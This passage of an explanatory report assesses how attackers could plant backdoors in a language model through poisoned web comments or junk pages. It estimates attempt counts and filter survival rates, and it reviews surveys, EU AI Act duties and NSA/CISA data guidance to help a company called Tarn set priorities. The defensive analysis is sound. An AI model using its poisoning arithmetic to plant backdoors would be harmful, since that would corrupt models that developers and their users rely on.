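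Until then, the evidence is on other people's websites. A site's server may have logged the network address behind a comment, but its owner has little reason to keep that log until September. Common Crawl keeps its copy of the comment longer, even if the attacker deletes the original. Each site owner sees only one odd comment, but an investigator who knows what to look for can search Common Crawl's archives for similar text.

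A quiet query log is therefore some evidence that nobody is making large numbers of attempts through the interface, but says nothing about poisoning.

### How defences multiply

At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker needs about 187,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the collection. The probability is the product of the survival rates at several stages, so halving any one of them doubles the number of attempts.

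| Change to Tarn's process | Inclusion probability | Attempts for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.134% | 187,000 |
| One measure that halves survival | 0.067% | 373,000 |
| Three such measures that work independently | 0.017% | 1.5 million |
| Removing every comment | 0% | Impossible by this path |

Halving survival is a weak defence against software because it only doubles the number of comments to post. The 187,000 attempts involve posting about 6,300 comments, and at one a minute, a computer would need about nine days instead of four and a half to post twice as many. Tarn needs measures that cut survival at least tenfold, or several measures that work together.

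Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of each page from successive crawls to flag pages where new user text has appeared. Tarn can't easily make that comparison while it deletes page addresses.

The effects multiply only if each measure catches poison that the others miss. Pages that accept anonymous comments probably also get new comments often, so the second and third measures would flag many of the same pages. If both remove the same half of the poison, the attacker needs twice as many attempts, not four times as many. Tarn should test the measures together on harmless planted text rather than multiply their separate results.

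Removing all comments blocks that path completely, but it does not remove pages the attacker publishes. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tracked pages generated by the tarpit Nepenthes. A reconstruction of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages, and one Nepenthes page also appeared in the released FineWeb dataset. Its text was gibberish, but FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with 0.985 confidence.

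By comparison, a comment on a saved page has about a 3.9% chance of surviving text extraction and the Dolma 3 filters. The two figures come from different filters, but they suggest that even carelessly written junk text on an attacker's own site gets through about as often as a planted comment.

Getting crawlers to save enough pages is harder. If 3.0% of saved pages remain, the attacker would need about 8,300 saved pages to keep 250, but the crawl that supplied the FineWeb page had captured only 34 of the Nepenthes pages. Tarn could therefore limit how many documents it accepts from one domain, which would force an attacker to run many sites.

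### What to fix first

Tarn can count jailbreaks, but has no count of poisoning attempts. It can still work out how likely a successful backdoor would have to be for the expected losses from poisoning to equal those from jailbreaks. If jailbreaks cost Tarn $200,000 a year and a backdoor would cost $20 million in retraining and lost sales, that chance is 1% a year. No published evidence shows whether the real chance is higher or lower.

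Given this uncertainty, Tarn should begin with measures that are cheap or that help against several attacks. It should first require confirmation for risky agent commands, then record where each document came from and set up a way to exclude pages from search quickly. Removing comments is also cheap, but Tarn should first check how much useful text it would lose, because the answers on a help forum may be the best part of the page. Expensive research into unknown triggers can wait until Tarn has tested whether a harmless backdoor survives its own training.

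### How practitioners rank the threats

In surveys done before chat assistants became widespread, practitioners worried more about poisoning than about crafted inputs (adversarial examples). *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) asked organisations which attack would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning and two chose crafted inputs. Only six organisations, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem.

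The paper suggests that the fame of Microsoft's chatbot Tay may explain the interest in poisoning. If so, the ranking rests partly on a case that may not have involved much poisoning.

*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) notes that practitioners were most concerned about model theft and poisoning, while most academic work had studied evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs to get a wrong output. Model theft works through the interface, so practitioners did not consider public training data more dangerous in every respect.

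*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) collected ratings from 139 practitioners.

| Attack | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.37 | 1.36 |
| Evasion | 1.99 | 1.61 |
| Backdoors | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| Membership inference | 1.71 | 1.81 |
| Model stealing | 1.71 | 1.79 |

The gap between poisoning and evasion is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and its p-value of 0.05 is borderline. People also rated backdoors well below poisoning, although poisoning is a common way to plant them. The ratings show how much each attack worried practitioners, not how often attacks happened or succeeded, so Tarn shouldn't use them as probabilities.

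### What official texts ask for

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act covers both routes. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no numerical standard and requires only solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Under Article 15(4), systems that keep learning in use must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

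The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

A general chat model like Tarn's is not automatically a high-risk system, but a customer who builds a recruitment tool on it may have to comply with Article 15(5) and ask Tarn for evidence. Tarn may also have duties of its own. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point to Article 55, which covers the cybersecurity of general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers of general-purpose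 models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

American guidance goes into more detail about data. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends recording where data came from in a signed log that nobody can alter unnoticed. It also recommends checking hashes and repeating security checks whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. CISA announced the guidance on 22 May in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

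Tarn would do badly by this standard, because it deletes its page addresses. The agencies say organisations should not use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly. They concede that filtering at web scale is "a best-effort endeavor" for which they can't yet prescribe precise methods. They suggest that buyers ask for a certificate that a model's training data included nothing known to be compromised. Tarn could truthfully sign one without looking for poison, so a customer should also ask what tests it ran.

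The agencies also recommend adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but Souly and colleagues found that this did little against a backdoor with a rare trigger. The agencies suggest that abrupt changes in a model's performance point to an attack and gradual ones to natural drift in the data. But a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger, and Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that attackers may deliberately work gradually.

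### Common errors of assessment

- Quoting a poison rate without its unit. If an attacker gets 250 comments of 50 tokens into Tarn's collection, they make up 20 times as large a share of its documents as of its tokens.
- Treating retrieval as training. If the chat repeats a false claim it has just found in a search, retraining the model won't help, and excluding the page might.
- Confusing the chance of success with the share of data poisoned. The 2025 guidance states that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia", but that figure is the chance of success for one well-timed edit.
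- Applying the 250-document result to every behaviour. It comes from one simple backdoor.
- Giving an attack success rate without the number of tries. The rate for at least one success in 32 tries can be far higher than the rate for a single try.
- Using query counts from image classifiers for a chat assistant. A median of 11 queries to change an image's label says nothing about how long a jailbreak takes.
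- Testing the wrong version. Post-training can strengthen or weaken the effect of poison, so Tarn has to test the model it actually sells.
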